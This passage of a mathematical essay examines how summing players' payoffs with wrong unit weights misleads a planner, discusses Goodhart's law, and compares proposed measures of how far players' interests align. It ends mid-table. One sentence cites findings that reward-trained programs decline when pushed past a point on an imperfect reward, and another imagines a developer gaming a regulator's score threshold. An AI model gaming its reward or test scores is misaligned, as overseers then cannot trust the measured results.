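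The adversarial kind involves other people with goals of their own. According to a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat with some caution, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Similarly, a player who knows that a planner will add up reported payoffs has a reason to exaggerate her own. But wrong weights in the sum can do harm even if everyone reports honestly.

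### Splitting a resource

Suppose that a planner divides one unit of a resource, giving t to the first player and 1 − t to the second. Each player's true utility is the square root of his or her share, so extra amounts do less good the more a player already has. The true total is √t + √(1 − t), which is highest at an equal split, where it is √2, or about 1.414. The planner instead maximises

k√t + √(1 − t)

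At the maximum, moving a little more of the resource to the first player must add as much to her term as it takes from his:

k/(2√t) = 1/(2√(1 − t))

Rearranging and squaring gives t = k²/(1 + k²). The players' true utilities are then k/√(1 + k²) and 1/√(1 + k²), so the true total is (k + 1)/√(1 + k²).

| k | First player's share | True total | Loss compared with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
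| 1 | 1/2 | 1.414 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 0.548 | 1.413 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1.342 | 5% |
| 10 | 100/101 | 1.095 | 23% |
| 100 | 10,000/10,001 | 1.010 | 29% |

The percentages are measured from a zero point at which neither player has anything. At k = 10 the second player keeps 1/101 of the resource, and his utility falls from 0.71 to 0.10. The total falls by only 23 per cent because the first player's gain offsets part of this loss. However large k becomes, the total never falls by more than about 29 per cent, because its lowest possible value is 1, when one player has everything.

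Small errors in the weight reduce the total utility very little. The squares of the two utilities add up to 1, so plotting one player's utility against the other's gives a quarter circle of possible outcomes. Near the equal split, a small move along the arc gives one player a gain that nearly equals the other's loss. An error of 10 per cent in the weight therefore lowers the total by only about a tenth of one per cent.

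Now suppose that each player's utility equals their share. The true total is t + (1 − t), which is 1 however the planner divides the resource. The planner maximises kt + (1 − t), which rises with t whenever k is above 1. Even at k = 1.01, the first player gets everything, but the true total is still 1. Someone who objects to this division must either care about how wellbeing is distributed or doubt that utility is linear.

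### Armstrong on when optimising a proxy is harmless

The linear case closely resembles an example in Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), where he defends a decision that looks like a failure of optimisation. A robot can stand on a left square or a right square, with another square between them. It assigns 50.1 per cent probability to a reward function that gives a reward of 1 for each turn on the left, and 49.9 per cent to one that gives 1 for each turn on the right. It maximises expected reward by going left and staying there forever. It seems wrong that such a small difference in probability should make the right square irrelevant.

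Armstrong asks what someone who cared only about the right square would have accepted before knowing which square the robot would find more probable. If it was equally likely to be either square, she would have had an even chance of getting everything she wanted. Alternating between the squares would have given her less, because the robot would waste turns crossing the middle. She would have had reason to accept the policy in advance, even though she regrets the result.

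We can apply the same test to the two players. Suppose neither knows which of them the planner will overweight, and each is equally likely to be favoured. With linear utilities, each has an even chance of getting everything or nothing. That gives an expected utility of 1/2, the same as an equal split, so neither has any reason to object. With square-root utilities and k = 10, each has an expected utility of 0.55, compared with 0.71 from an equal split, so both would reject the planner's method.

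Armstrong finds the same contrast in the robot's case. He changes the rewards so that they fall slowly as the robot spends time on a square, with the next turn worth 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there. If the robot also discounts future rewards, its best policy now takes it to both squares infinitely often, whatever positive probabilities it assigns to the two functions. He suggests that we fear proxies partly because we know that our values have diminishing returns, so that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both.

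He also describes the difference in terms of the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Small errors in the weights have small effects if the boundary is rounded, but can move the outcome to one end if it is flat. In the splitting example, the quarter circle is a rounded boundary and the straight line is a flat one.

But Armstrong's reassurance depends on conditions that summed payoffs often fail to meet. One is that the error is equally likely to favour either side. The tenant in the traffic example knows in advance that her interests will count for less in a dollar total, so she has no reason to accept it. Another is that the reward functions have already been normalised, or put on suitable scales. For payoffs, the right scale is itself in dispute, so the argument can't establish that adding unnormalised payoffs is safe.

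In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah added the caveat that Armstrong's robot cannot learn which reward function is correct. If it could learn, maximising the expected reward as though it could not would almost always be worse. Similarly, a planner who can gather evidence about how the players' gains compare should usually do so before dividing the resource.

### How the options limit the harm

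Wrong weights can lower the true total even when utilities are linear. In the splitting example, the true total stays the same only because both players benefit equally from the resource. Suppose instead that each unit is truly worth 0.2 to the first player and 1 to the second. At k = 10 the planner counts the first player's benefit as 2 per unit and gives her everything. The true total is then 0.2 when it could have been 1, a loss of 80 per cent.

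There is a limit to how bad the loss can be. Measure each player's utility from his or her worst outcome, so that no utility is negative, and let k be at least 1. If the planner chooses x when y is truly best, then

k·G(x) ≥ M(x) ≥ M(y) ≥ G(y)

The middle step holds because the planner chose x, and the outer two hold because the first player's utility is multiplied by k in M and the second's by 1. The true total is therefore at least 1/k of the best available. At k = 10 the loss can be up to 90 per cent. It is nearly that large when the planner must choose between a benefit of 1 to the first player and a benefit of 9.9 to the second. These add 10 and 9.9 to M, so the planner picks the first.

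The prisoner's dilemma has only four outcomes under pure strategies, so the planner's choice stays the same until k passes 1.5. Even at k = 10, the true total falls only from 6 to 5. In the splitting example, a rule that guarantees each player at least a fifth of the resource would limit the loss to 5 per cent, however large k was.

Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) examines a related problem, using a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy leaves out some of the features that matter. When resources are limited, maximising such a proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources keeping a feature above that level could be used for something the proxy counts.

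Neth points out that this doesn't yet show that the result is bad, and proposes a condition, Minimal Balance, which holds if every truly best outcome keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Suppose the planner ignores the second player. With square-root benefits, the only best division gives the second player half, so Minimal Balance holds, and ignoring him lowers the total by 29 per cent. With equal linear benefits, giving him nothing is one of many best divisions, so the condition fails and ignoring him doesn't lower the total.

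Neth distinguishes a proxy with the wrong weights from one that leaves something out, and his theorem about omitted features covers only the latter. In the splitting example, even a badly underweighted player gets a little if utilities are square roots, but if they are linear, a player underweighted by just 1 per cent gets no more than one the planner leaves out entirely.

Whether this is an instance of Goodhart's law also depends on what we compare the result with. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first, that maximising a proxy does less for the goal than maximising the goal itself, is almost true by definition. The second, that pushing the proxy far enough makes the goal decline, is not true of every proxy. His counterexample is a planner who cares about total wellbeing but maximises the wellbeing of whoever is worst off.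 If each person's wellbeing is the square root of their share of the resource, this planner would split the resource equally and so reach the highest possible total.

The sum with k = 10 can follow the pattern in the stronger claim. Suppose each player starts with a quarter of the resource and half is unused, so the true total is 1. If the planner first divides the unused half equally between the players, M rises from 5.5 to 7.8 and the true total rises to 1.41. If the planner then moves resources to the first player until M reaches its maximum of 10.05, the true total falls to 1.09. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports that programs trained by reward often show this kind of decline when they optimise an imperfect reward past a critical point.

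Neth measures the two comparisons separately. Ideal proxy loss is the shortfall from the best possible outcome, here 1.41 − 1.09, or 0.32. Actual proxy loss is the shortfall from the starting outcome. If the players started with an equal split, the actual loss is also 0.32. But if the second player originally held the whole resource, the true total started at 1, and even the planner with the wrong weights raised it to 1.09.

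### If there is no common unit

All these losses depend on k = 1 being correct. Suppose instead that no value of k is correct. One planner uses k = 1 and divides the resource equally, while another uses k = 10 and leaves the second player 1/101. By each planner's measure, the other's division loses 23 per cent of the possible total. Each can accuse the other of maximising a faulty proxy, but there is no true total that either has failed to maximise.

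For comparison, Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* describes a factory that wants nails but maximises the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. We can count the nails and see how far the proxy has gone wrong. Armstrong notes that the difference between a goal and a proxy makes sense when both are particular functions, but not when we know each only up to a positive affine transformation. Subtracting one such function from another leaves two multipliers free instead of one, so the size of the gap is not fixed. Adding two players' utilities also leaves two multipliers free, and the extra one is k.

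Neth sets aside the problem of interpersonal comparison, which he calls "orthogonal" to his own. If the features in his model are different people's wellbeing, he writes, the model assumes that we have already solved that problem. Separating the two problems seems right. Some of his results still hold if we replace the true utility function with any other that ranks outcomes in the same order, but this does not help here, because changing one player's unit can change the order.

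Charlie Steiner raises a similar doubt about a single person's values in *Goodhart: Endgame*. He argues that in most familiar examples of Goodhart's law, people are plainly wrong about what optimising a proxy will lead to, and it does no harm to assume that they have true values that the proxy misses. But humans are physical systems and may not contain one fixed set of preferences. If he is right, there may be no true welfare for the sum to measure, even before we try to compare one person's with another's.

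If the target is real and the proxy is faulty, the remedy is to measure better or to follow a policy that Neth discusses and stop optimising when the true value starts to fall. If there is no common unit, we cannot follow that policy. Once the whole resource is in use, every change in the division helps one player and hurts the other, and no observation could show whether the total has gone up or down. Someone has to decide how to weigh one player's gains against the other's, or use a rule that doesn't require an exchange rate. In that case, the objection to the planner who uses k = 10 is that the choice of k was arbitrary, and it applies equally to a planner who uses k = 1 merely because that is how the table was given.

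Our knowledge may also fall between these extremes. Suppose we know only that the correct k is between 1/2 and 2. The best division then gives the first player between 1/5 and 4/5 of the resource. Even without knowing k exactly, we can say that a planner who gives her 100/101 has made a mistake. That division loses between 7 and 47 per cent of the possible total, while an equal split loses at most 5 per cent.

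## How does a score between the worst and best attainable sums work?

In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Turner asked how to measure, with a single number, how far two players' interests agree. Constant-sum games, such as matching pennies, are at one extreme because the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so one player can gain only what the other loses. Common-payoff games are at the other extreme. Both players get the same payoff in every outcome, like two friends who have lost each other in a crowd and only want to end up in the same place. Turner wanted a way to calculate where the prisoner's dilemma falls between these extremes.

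He suggested several conditions for the measure. Constant-sum games should get the lowest value and common-payoff games the highest. The measure should probably depend on the strategies the players use, since one part of a game may set them against each other while another gives them a shared goal. It need not give both players the same value, because one might always cooperate while the other always defects. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, should not change the result.

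Jonas Moss treated agreement as a question of welfare. His coefficient measures where the sum of the players' expected payoffs falls between a worst case and a best case. The worst case is the lowest sum in any cell of the payoff table. The best case is the row player's highest payoff anywhere in the table plus the column player's highest, even if these are in different cells. The coefficient is the sum of expected payoffs minus the worst case, divided by the best case minus the worst case.

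Moss's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defection gives 3 to the defector and 0 to the other. The sums are 4, 2 and 3 respectively. The worst case is the lowest sum, 2, and the best case adds each player's highest payoff, 3 + 3 = 6. Mutual cooperation therefore scores 1/2, a lone defection 1/4 and mutual defection 0. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, the score is (p + q)/4. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so Moss puts the players' alignment at 0 when both are rational.

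One critic thought mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma should score 1, because each player is then doing the best they can for the other. Moss replied that the players are not doing the best they can for themselves. He thought no outcome of the game should get the highest score, because none fully satisfies both players. He noted that mutual cooperation would score 1 if the best case were the highest sum in any single cell, but he rejected this change because constant-sum games would then have the highest alignment instead of the lowest.

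The worst-to-best score is the version Moss rejected. His objection is good if we want to measure how far the players' interests agree. But the highest attainable sum is a better standard for judging how well a group did with the options it had, because it doesn't penalise the players for missing a total that no outcome gives.

### Computing the score

Suppose that the payoffs share a unit. We can compute the score for any finite game in four steps.

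1. Add the players' payoffs in each cell of the table.
2. Find the lowest of these sums, L, and the highest, U.
3. Work out the expected sum, S, for the strategies the players use.
4. Calculate (S − L)/(U − L).

In the running game, the sums are 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for either lone defection and 2 for mutual defection. The worst attainable sum, L, is therefore 2, and the best, U, is 6. Mutual cooperation scores (6 − 2)/4 = 1, a lone defection scores (5 − 2)/4 = 0.75 and mutual defection scores 0.

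The same steps work when players randomise. If the row player tosses a fair coin and the column player cooperates with probability 0.8, their expected payoffs are 3.3 and 1.8, as we saw earlier. S is then 5.1, and the score is (5.1 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.775.

We can find L and U from the cells alone, without searching through the infinitely many mixed strategies. Let pᵢ be the probability that the row player chooses row i and qⱼ the probability that the column player chooses column j. If their payoffs in that cell are aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ, the expected sum is

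S = Σ pᵢqⱼ(aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ)

The weights pᵢqⱼ are never negative and add up to 1, so S is a weighted average of the sums in the cells and must lie between the lowest and highest of them. Players can reach either extreme by choosing its row and column with certainty, so L and U always occur at pure strategies. The same argument works for any number of players, and for players who coordinate their choices with a shared coin toss.

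If someone ranks gambles by their expected sum, a score of 0.75 for a lone defection means that she is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of mutual cooperation and a 1/4 chance of mutual defection, because 3/4 × 6 + 1/4 × 2 = 5. The score therefore measures the group's total in the same way that the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction measured one person's preferences over holidays.

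### Changes that leave the score the same

The ratios between the sums change when we add a constant to one player's payoffs, but the score does not. We saw that giving each player a separate constant and everyone the same positive multiplier b just multiplies every difference between sums by b. The score is one such difference divided by another, so it becomes

b(S − L) / b(U − L) = (S − L)/(U − L)

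If we add 10 to each of the row player's payoffs, for example, a lone defection still scores (15 − 12)/(16 − 12) = 0.75. Moss pointed out that his coefficient also has this property, and the proof is the same.

These are exactly the changes that lose no information under unit comparability, so using the score is justified whenever ranking outcomes by their sum is justified. But it does not meet Turner's last condition, because multiplying only one player's payoffs can change the score.

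The normalised score is useful for comparing games. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two self-driving cars that can each take the autobahn or a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront.

| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
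|---|---|---|
| **First car: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and their payoffs add up to 6. The prisoners in the running example also get a sum of 6 if they both cooperate. That is the most they can get, but the cars could have reached 8 by taking different roads. The cars' lowest possible sum is 0, so they score 6/8 = 0.75, while the cooperating prisoners score 1. When players follow their own interests, the cars lose a quarter of the available range and the prisoners lose all of it.

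We could not have read this from the raw sums, because the two games may have different zeros or stakes. But the score leaves out how large the stakes are. The cars would still score 0.75 if all their payoffs were a thousand times larger, and averaging scores over many games would give trivial games as much weight as serious ones.

Within one game, the score ranks outcomes exactly as the sum does, because subtracting L and dividing by U − L doesn't change their order. A planner who uses the wrong unit for one player will therefore choose the same outcome, and cause the same harm, whether they maximise the score or the faulty sum.

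### When every outcome has the same sum

Suppose the winner of matching pennies gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Every sum is 0, so S, L and U are all 0 and the score is 0/0. The score is also 0/0 in every other constant-sum game. For example, when two players with linear utilities divide a resource, the score is undefined for every division, including one that gives everything to one player.

Games that are almost constant-sum don't give us a value to fill the gap. Suppose the row player in matching pennies gets an extra 0.001 if both coins show heads. That outcome now has a sum of 0.001 and scores 1, while the other three have a sum of 0 and score 0. If we attach the bonus to two tails instead, two tails scores 1 and two heads scores 0. This happens however small the bonus is, so the scores don't approach a single value as the bonus disappears. A score of 0 or 1 can therefore reflect a negligible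 difference in sums, which readers can see only if we report U − L alongside it.

Moss raised a related puzzle about Turner's question. In a game where both players get 1 whatever they do, Turner's conditions require both the lowest value, because the sum is constant, and the highest, because the players have a common payoff. Moss's coefficient is 0/0 here, and he set it to 1 because the players get the best possible outcome however they play. He compared this to explaining the variation in a quantity that never varies, where he would say we have explained all of it.

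His convention is reasonable for his own coefficient, which is undefined only if neither player's payoff ever changes. If we applied it to the worst-to-best score, all outcomes of matching pennies would score 1, although every outcome gives one player her worst payoff. Setting the score to 0 would be just as misleading, since no outcome has a higher total than any other. It seems better to leave the score undefined and report that the total is constant. Someone who cares only about the total then has no reason to prefer any outcome, and someone who does prefer one, such as an equal division of the resource, must value something besides the total.

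### Comparing the sum with ideal bounds

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish the best and worst totals that players can reach from the ideal and pessimal totals. The ideal total is the sum of each player's best payoff, even if no single outcome gives them all, and the pessimal total is the same sum for worst payoffs. They use averages instead of sums, but this doesn't change a score because the number of players cancels.

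In the running game, each player's payoffs range from 0 to 5, so the ideal bounds are 0 and 10. Neither is attainable, because a player gets 5 only when the other gets 0. Moss's coefficient uses the lowest attainable sum as its lower bound and the ideal total as its upper bound.

| | Attainable bounds | Moss's bounds | Ideal bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds in the running game | 2 and 6 | 2 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
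| Both cooperate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One player defects alone | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Any outcome of matching pennies | 0/0 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three versions rank a game's outcomes in the same order, and their scores don't change if we add a constant to any player's payoffs or multiply everyone's payoffs by the same positive number. They differ in how conflict between players affects the scores. In a game where both players can get their best payoffs together, the best outcome scores 1 with any of the bounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation scores 1 with attainable bounds but only 0.6 with ideal bounds, because each player would rather exploit the other.

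Ideal bounds can also show how much a group loses through self-interest. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the gap between the best attainable total and the total in a game's only equilibrium can be as close as we like to the whole ideal range. For example, a prisoner's dilemma could have payoffs of 0.99 each for mutual cooperation, 0.01 each for mutual defection, and 1 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. Both players still defect, and the score with ideal bounds falls from 0.99 under mutual cooperation to 0.01. In the running game it falls from 0.6 to 0.2. With attainable bounds the score falls from 1 to 0 in both games, so it doesn't show that the loss is larger in one than in the other.

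However, a middling score with ideal bounds doesn't mean that the players have achieved half of what they could. In any two-player constant-sum game where the payoffs vary, the score is 0.5 whatever the players do, because one player's best payoff comes with the other's worst, which puts the total midway between the ideal bounds. If n people divide a fixed sum of money and each could get all or none of it, the score is 1/n, so it falls as n grows even though the total stays the same.

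Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, use the same upper bounds to separate two reasons why a group may fall short of the ideal total. The actual sum can't exceed the highest attainable sum, which can't exceed the ideal total. When both prisoners defect, these three numbers are 2, 6 and 10. The gap between 2 and 6 comes from a failure to coordinate on the best available outcome. The gap between 6 and 10 comes from the players' conflicting interests, so coordination can't close it.

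They propose measuring alignment as the negative of the second gap, which gives −4 in the running game. Because they don't divide by anything, multiplying all the payoffs by ten changes this to −40. They also find that matching pennies and their version of the prisoner's dilemma both score −2, which they attribute to arbitrary choices about the size of the payoffs. Moss's coefficient and the score with ideal bounds avoid this problem by dividing by a range.

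The two-gap analysis is still useful and can be combined with that division. With ideal bounds, mutual defection falls 0.8 short of the top of the scale, 0.4 from poor coordination and 0.4 from conflict. A single score with attainable bounds measures only the shortfall from poor coordination, while one with ideal bounds adds the two together.

### Does the score measure agreement or welfare?

Stavrianos and Turner set out criteria for a measure of alignment, similar to those in Turner's original question. The measure should be highest for common-payoff games and lowest for constant-sum games. It should also respect positive affine transformations of the payoffs, and the strongest version of this criterion allows a different transformation for each player. They also distinguish global measures, which depend only on the game, from local ones, which also depend on the strategies. We can turn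 a local measure into a global one by choosing a natural set of strategies for each game.

The worst-to-best score is local, meaning that it rates a single outcome rather than the whole game. Evaluating it at the equilibrium gives the running game a value of 0, but many games have several equilibria. The two friends in the crowd score 1 if they both go to the fountain or both go to the gate. If they go to different places, they score 0 even though their interests agree completely, because the score measures only how well things turned out.

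Some critics objected to the question itself because payoffs in standard game theory already reflect everything a player cares about, including how the other player fares. On this view, the payoff table determines how far the players' interests agree, and someone who doesn't try to maximise her payoff is not playing the game in the table. Turner replied that he took a payoff to represent how good an outcome is for a player, without assuming that she always chooses her best response.

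This disagreement also matters for welfare, because payoffs that include concern for others can count the same benefit twice. Suppose the numbers in the running game are material benefits, and the row player cares equally about her own benefit and the column player's. Her payoffs are then the original sums: 6 when both cooperate, 5 when either defects alone and 2 when both defect. If the column player cares only about himself, the new totals are 9 for mutual cooperation, 10 for his lone defection, 5 for hers and 3 for mutual defection. His lone defection now scores 1 and mutual cooperation scores 6/7, so her concern for him gives the highest score to the outcome in which he exploits her, even though she prefers mutual cooperation. To measure welfare, the score needs payoffs that represent how well each player fares, as Turner intended, rather than everything each player wants.

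### Correlation between payoffs

Several people suggested measuring agreement by the correlation between the players' payoffs across the cells of the table. This correlation is −1 in matching pennies, 1 in any common-payoff game where the payoffs vary, and about −0.69 in the running game. Unlike the worst-to-best score, it doesn't change if we multiply only one player's payoffs by a positive number. One participant favoured it partly for this reason, since different players' utilities are not comparable.

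Turner and Moss both objected that a simple correlation gives every cell the same weight. Moss saw no reason to assume that players choose each of their strategies equally often, and Turner worried that outcomes no sensible player would bring about could dominate the result. We can see the problem in this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | −10, 10 | 1, 1 |

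The row player does better with Top whatever the column player does. If she chooses Top, both players prefer Right, which gives them 2 each. Yet the correlation is about −0.98, almost as low as in matching pennies, because one cell has large opposing payoffs.

We could instead weight the cells by how often they occur. But Stavrianos and Turner note that the closely related covariance is zero whenever both players use pure strategies. Only one outcome can then occur, so there is no variation to compare. A correlation sensibly describes the players' interests over a set of outcomes, but we cannot use it to judge which of those outcomes is better for the group.

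Sourbut and colleagues propose a measure of collective alignment that also uses all the cells. They require it to reach 1 only if the players have identical preferences over gambles, and it falls as each player's preferences get further from those of an imaginary player who wants to maximise total welfare. To calculate it, they put everyone's payoffs on a standard scale, but give more weight to players whose original payoffs varied more. With the settings from their experiments, the running game scores about 0.08 and matching pennies scores 0.

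This weighting again requires a common unit. If we multiply the row player's payoffs by ten, collective alignment in the running game rises from 0.08 to about 0.70, because the imaginary welfare maximiser now has almost the same preferences as she does. Sourbut and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. They require the measures for individual players to stay the same under changes of scale that preserve individual preferences, but a collective measure only has to stay the same under changes that preserve the group's ranking of outcomes.

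### How good is one player's action for the other?

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure that never adds two people's payoffs. To find how aligned the column player is with the row player, hold her strategy fixed and look at how his choice affects her. If V is her expected payoff, and V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest that any choice of his could have given her, his alignment with her is

(V − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)

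This has the same form as the worst-to-best score, but all three numbers are on one player's scale. Any change to her zero or unit cancels out, and the other player's payoffs don't appear. It therefore meets Turner's condition about rescaling each player separately, and Turner accepted it as a solution to his problem.

In the running game, cooperating gives the other player the highest payoff they could have had and defecting gives them the lowest, so a cooperator scores 1 and a defector scores 0, whatever the other player does. Even in a constant-sum game, a player who deliberately loses is perfectly aligned with the winner. A player who tries to win chooses the strategy that is worst for the opponent and scores 0.

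The measure can also be undefined. When both players of matching pennies randomise equally, neither can affect the other's expected payoff, so the formula gives 0/0. Turner suggested using 1, since a player who can't affect the other can't act against her. Kosoy preferred to leave it undefined, because we could equally well describe that player as completely for or against the other. She also suggested letting one player choose after seeing the other's strategy.

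One critic argued that the measure is suited to a different question from Turner's. An action can be good or bad for someone, but when we ask whether an agent is aligned with us, we usually want to know how it tends to act across many situations. This criticism is fair if we use one action to judge an agent, but it matters less if we want to judge the action itself. Kosoy's measure does that without comparing one player's utility with another's.

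The measure gives each player a score but doesn't combine the two scores into a judgement about the group. If only the row player defects, she scores 0 and the column player scores 1. If only the column player defects, the scores are reversed. We can't tell from the scores which outcome is better overall, and averaging them would treat the two players' ranges of possible effects on each other as equally important.

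Another example from the discussion shows that the sum, in turn, can miss when one player gains at another's expense. Alice and Bob each choose 1 or 2. Alice's payoff is Bob's number plus her own, and Bob's payoff is his number minus hers. If Bob chooses 2 instead of 1, both players gain 1, but if Alice does, she gains 1 and Bob loses 1. The payoffs always add up to twice Bob's number, so the worst-to-best score is 1 if he chooses 2 and 0 if he chooses 1. Alice's choice doesn't affect this score, because her gain and Bob's loss cancel out. On Kosoy's measure, however, she scores 0 if she chooses 2 and 1 if she chooses 1.

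## What does that score leave unsolved?

The worst-to-best score, (S − L)/(U − L), is a positive affine transformation of the plain sum S, because L and U are the same for every outcome of a game. It therefore ranks outcomes, and gambles between them, exactly as the sum does, so any mistake in how the sum weights the players remains.

Suppose the table makes the row player's payoffs k times too large. If we measure both players' gains in the correct unit, moving from one outcome to another changes the score by

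(k × her gain + his gain)/(U − L)

Dividing by U − L scales her gain and his by the same factor, so one unit of hers still has the same effect as k units of his. Replacing L and U with two other numbers would not change this.

### Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten

When we multiply the row player's payoffs in the running game by 10, L becomes 5 and U becomes 50. Mutual cooperation now scores (33 − 5)/45, or 0.62, and mutual defection scores (11 − 5)/45, or 0.13. The table also shows the scores with ideal bounds.

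| Outcome | Attainable bounds, k = 1 | Attainable bounds, k = 10 | Ideal bounds, k = 1 | Ideal bounds, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Row player defects alone | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Column player defects alone | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Neither player's preferences have changed, but the two outcomes where one player exploits the other no longer score the same. The outcome where she exploits him now scores 1, and the one where he exploits her scores 0. As k increases further, the scores with attainable bounds approach 0.6, 1, 0 and 0.2, reading down the table. These are the row player's payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the score ends up measuring how well she does, and the column player's payoffs have almost no effect on it.

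A score of 0.62 has no unit because the formula removes the unit of the total. This is why computer scientists use the same formula, called the differential approximation ratio, to judge approximate solutions to optimisation problems. But the players' payoffs still have to be put on a common scale before they are summed. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten gives a different sum to optimise, and the formula provides no way to determine which sum is right.

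Sourbut and colleagues find the same difficulty when people delegate decisions to machines. Suppose each person's machine has exactly the same preferences as its owner, and the machines choose the outcome with the highest total utility for themselves. This guarantees only that no person could gain without another losing. To prove that the people's own total is also as high as possible, they have to assume that every machine scales its owner's utilities by the same factor. If the row player's machine multiplies her payoffs by ten and the column player's machine keeps his unchanged, the machines will choose the outcome where only she defects. That outcome scores 1 on the machines' payoffs but only 0.75 on the people's.

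### Why ideal bounds don't help

Ideal bounds may seem more promising, because we calculate them from each player's own best and worst payoffs. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances between the two players' worst and best payoffs, and let v₁ and v₂ be their payoffs at some outcome after we set each player's worst to 0 and best to 1. The total then lies r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ above the lower bound, and the two bounds are r₁ + r₂ apart. The score is therefore

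[r₁/(r₁ + r₂)] × v₁ + [r₂/(r₁ + r₂)] × v₂

This score is an average of the two rescaled payoffs, weighted by each player's share of the combined range. In the original game both ranges are 5, so each player's weight is 1/2. When we multiply the row player's payoffs by 10, her range becomes 50 and her weight rises to 10/11. If she alone defects, her rescaled payoff is 1 and his is 0, so the outcome scores 10/11, or 0.91. If he alone defects, the outcome scores 1/11, or 0.09.

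Mutual cooperation still scores 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2, because in each case both players are equally far up their own scales, so every weighted average of their positions is the same. An analyst who tested the score only on these two outcomes would wrongly conclude that her choice of unit didn't matter. Fixing both weights at 1/2 would remove the influence of the ranges, but that is a different remedy, equivalent to rescaling each player's payoffs before adding them.

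### Options that nobody uses

The score also depends on which outcomes we count as attainable, even if everyone agrees on the units. Suppose the row player in the original game can also sabotage the interaction, which gives both players −100 whatever the column player does. She would always do better by defecting, so she never uses this option, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But the lowest attainable sum falls from 2 to −200. Mutual defection now scores

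(2 + 200)/(6 + 200) = 202/206

or about 0.98. Its score was 0 before, although the players do the same things and get the same payoffs. A lone defection scores 0.995 and mutual cooperation still scores 1.

The order of these outcomes hasn't changed, so the score can still be used to choose between them. But it is misleading when read as a grade. Suppose a regulator requires negotiation software to score at least 0.9 in a standard test. A developer whose programs always defect could pass by adding a sabotage option to the test, without making the programs any better at cooperating.

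Critics could use the same trick in the other direction by adding an outcome with huge payoffs. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* acknowledges that an implausible piece of good fortune, such as winning the lottery, can drastically change its own measure. It attributes this to measuring a whole game without considering how people play it, which leaves no way to identify a scenario as implausible. The worst-to-best score uses the players' strategies to find S, but it has the same problem because L and U come from the whole game.

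*Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (2024) gives an example in which an extreme outcome sets the top of the scale. The game has two equilibria, with average payoffs of 1.5 and 2, and another outcome that pays each player 100. Dividing the average at the better equilibrium by the highest attainable average gives an efficiency of 2 per cent, which the paper calls a huge waste. That description is fair if a small change to the rules would lead the players to the outcome that pays 100, and the paper aims to find such changes. If nothing could lead them there, we would learn very little from the 2 per cent about how well they had played.

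This problem can arise without any dishonesty. In the earlier example of two cars choosing between the autobahn and the beachfront, both take the autobahn and score 0.75. But real cars can also crash. If we add a crash with a utility of −1,000 for each car, the same congested drive scores 2,006/2,008, or 0.999. The original table reasonably leaves out crashes because neither car would choose one, but that decision determines whether the result looks mediocre or nearly perfect.

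### Restricting the options

Every payoff table leaves something out, so we might require modellers to include only plausible options. But it is hard to find a rule for deciding which options are plausible.

Game theorists often remove dominated options, which a player has no reason to choose. This would exclude sabotage, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would also exclude cooperation. Only mutual defection would remain, and the score would be 0/0.

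Repeated removal can do the same in games where the problem is less obvious. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small traveler's dilemma among the games it uses to test language models. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower price, with $2 added for the player who named it and $2 taken from the other. Naming $5 is never better than naming $4 and sometimes worse, so we can remove it. The same reasoning then removes $4, and after that $3. Both players are left naming $2, for a total of $4, when they could have had $10. A test that removes every option a self-interested player would reject therefore also removes the outcomes we need to measure how much the group loses through self-interest.

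If we instead take the bounds only from outcomes that players have reached, they depend on who has played so far. Sourbut and colleagues point out that judging how capable agents are requires comparing what they achieved with better and worse alternatives, which agents of fixed ability might never produce. If every pair we observe defects, we again have only one outcome and a score of 0/0.

That leaves the modeller's judgement, which is often good enough. Most people would agree that a test of route planning should exclude deliberate crashes. But the modeller should settle the list of options before seeing the results and publish it with the score.

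### Measuring from a different baseline

Another response is to keep all the options but set the zero of the scale at a chosen baseline sum B instead of the worst attainable sum. The score becomes (S − B)/(U − B). The next table shows mutual defection's score under four baselines, in the original game and after we add sabotage. When both players can sabotage, each gets −100 if either does.

| Baseline | Original game | Row player can sabotage | Both players can sabotage |
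|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attainable sum | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
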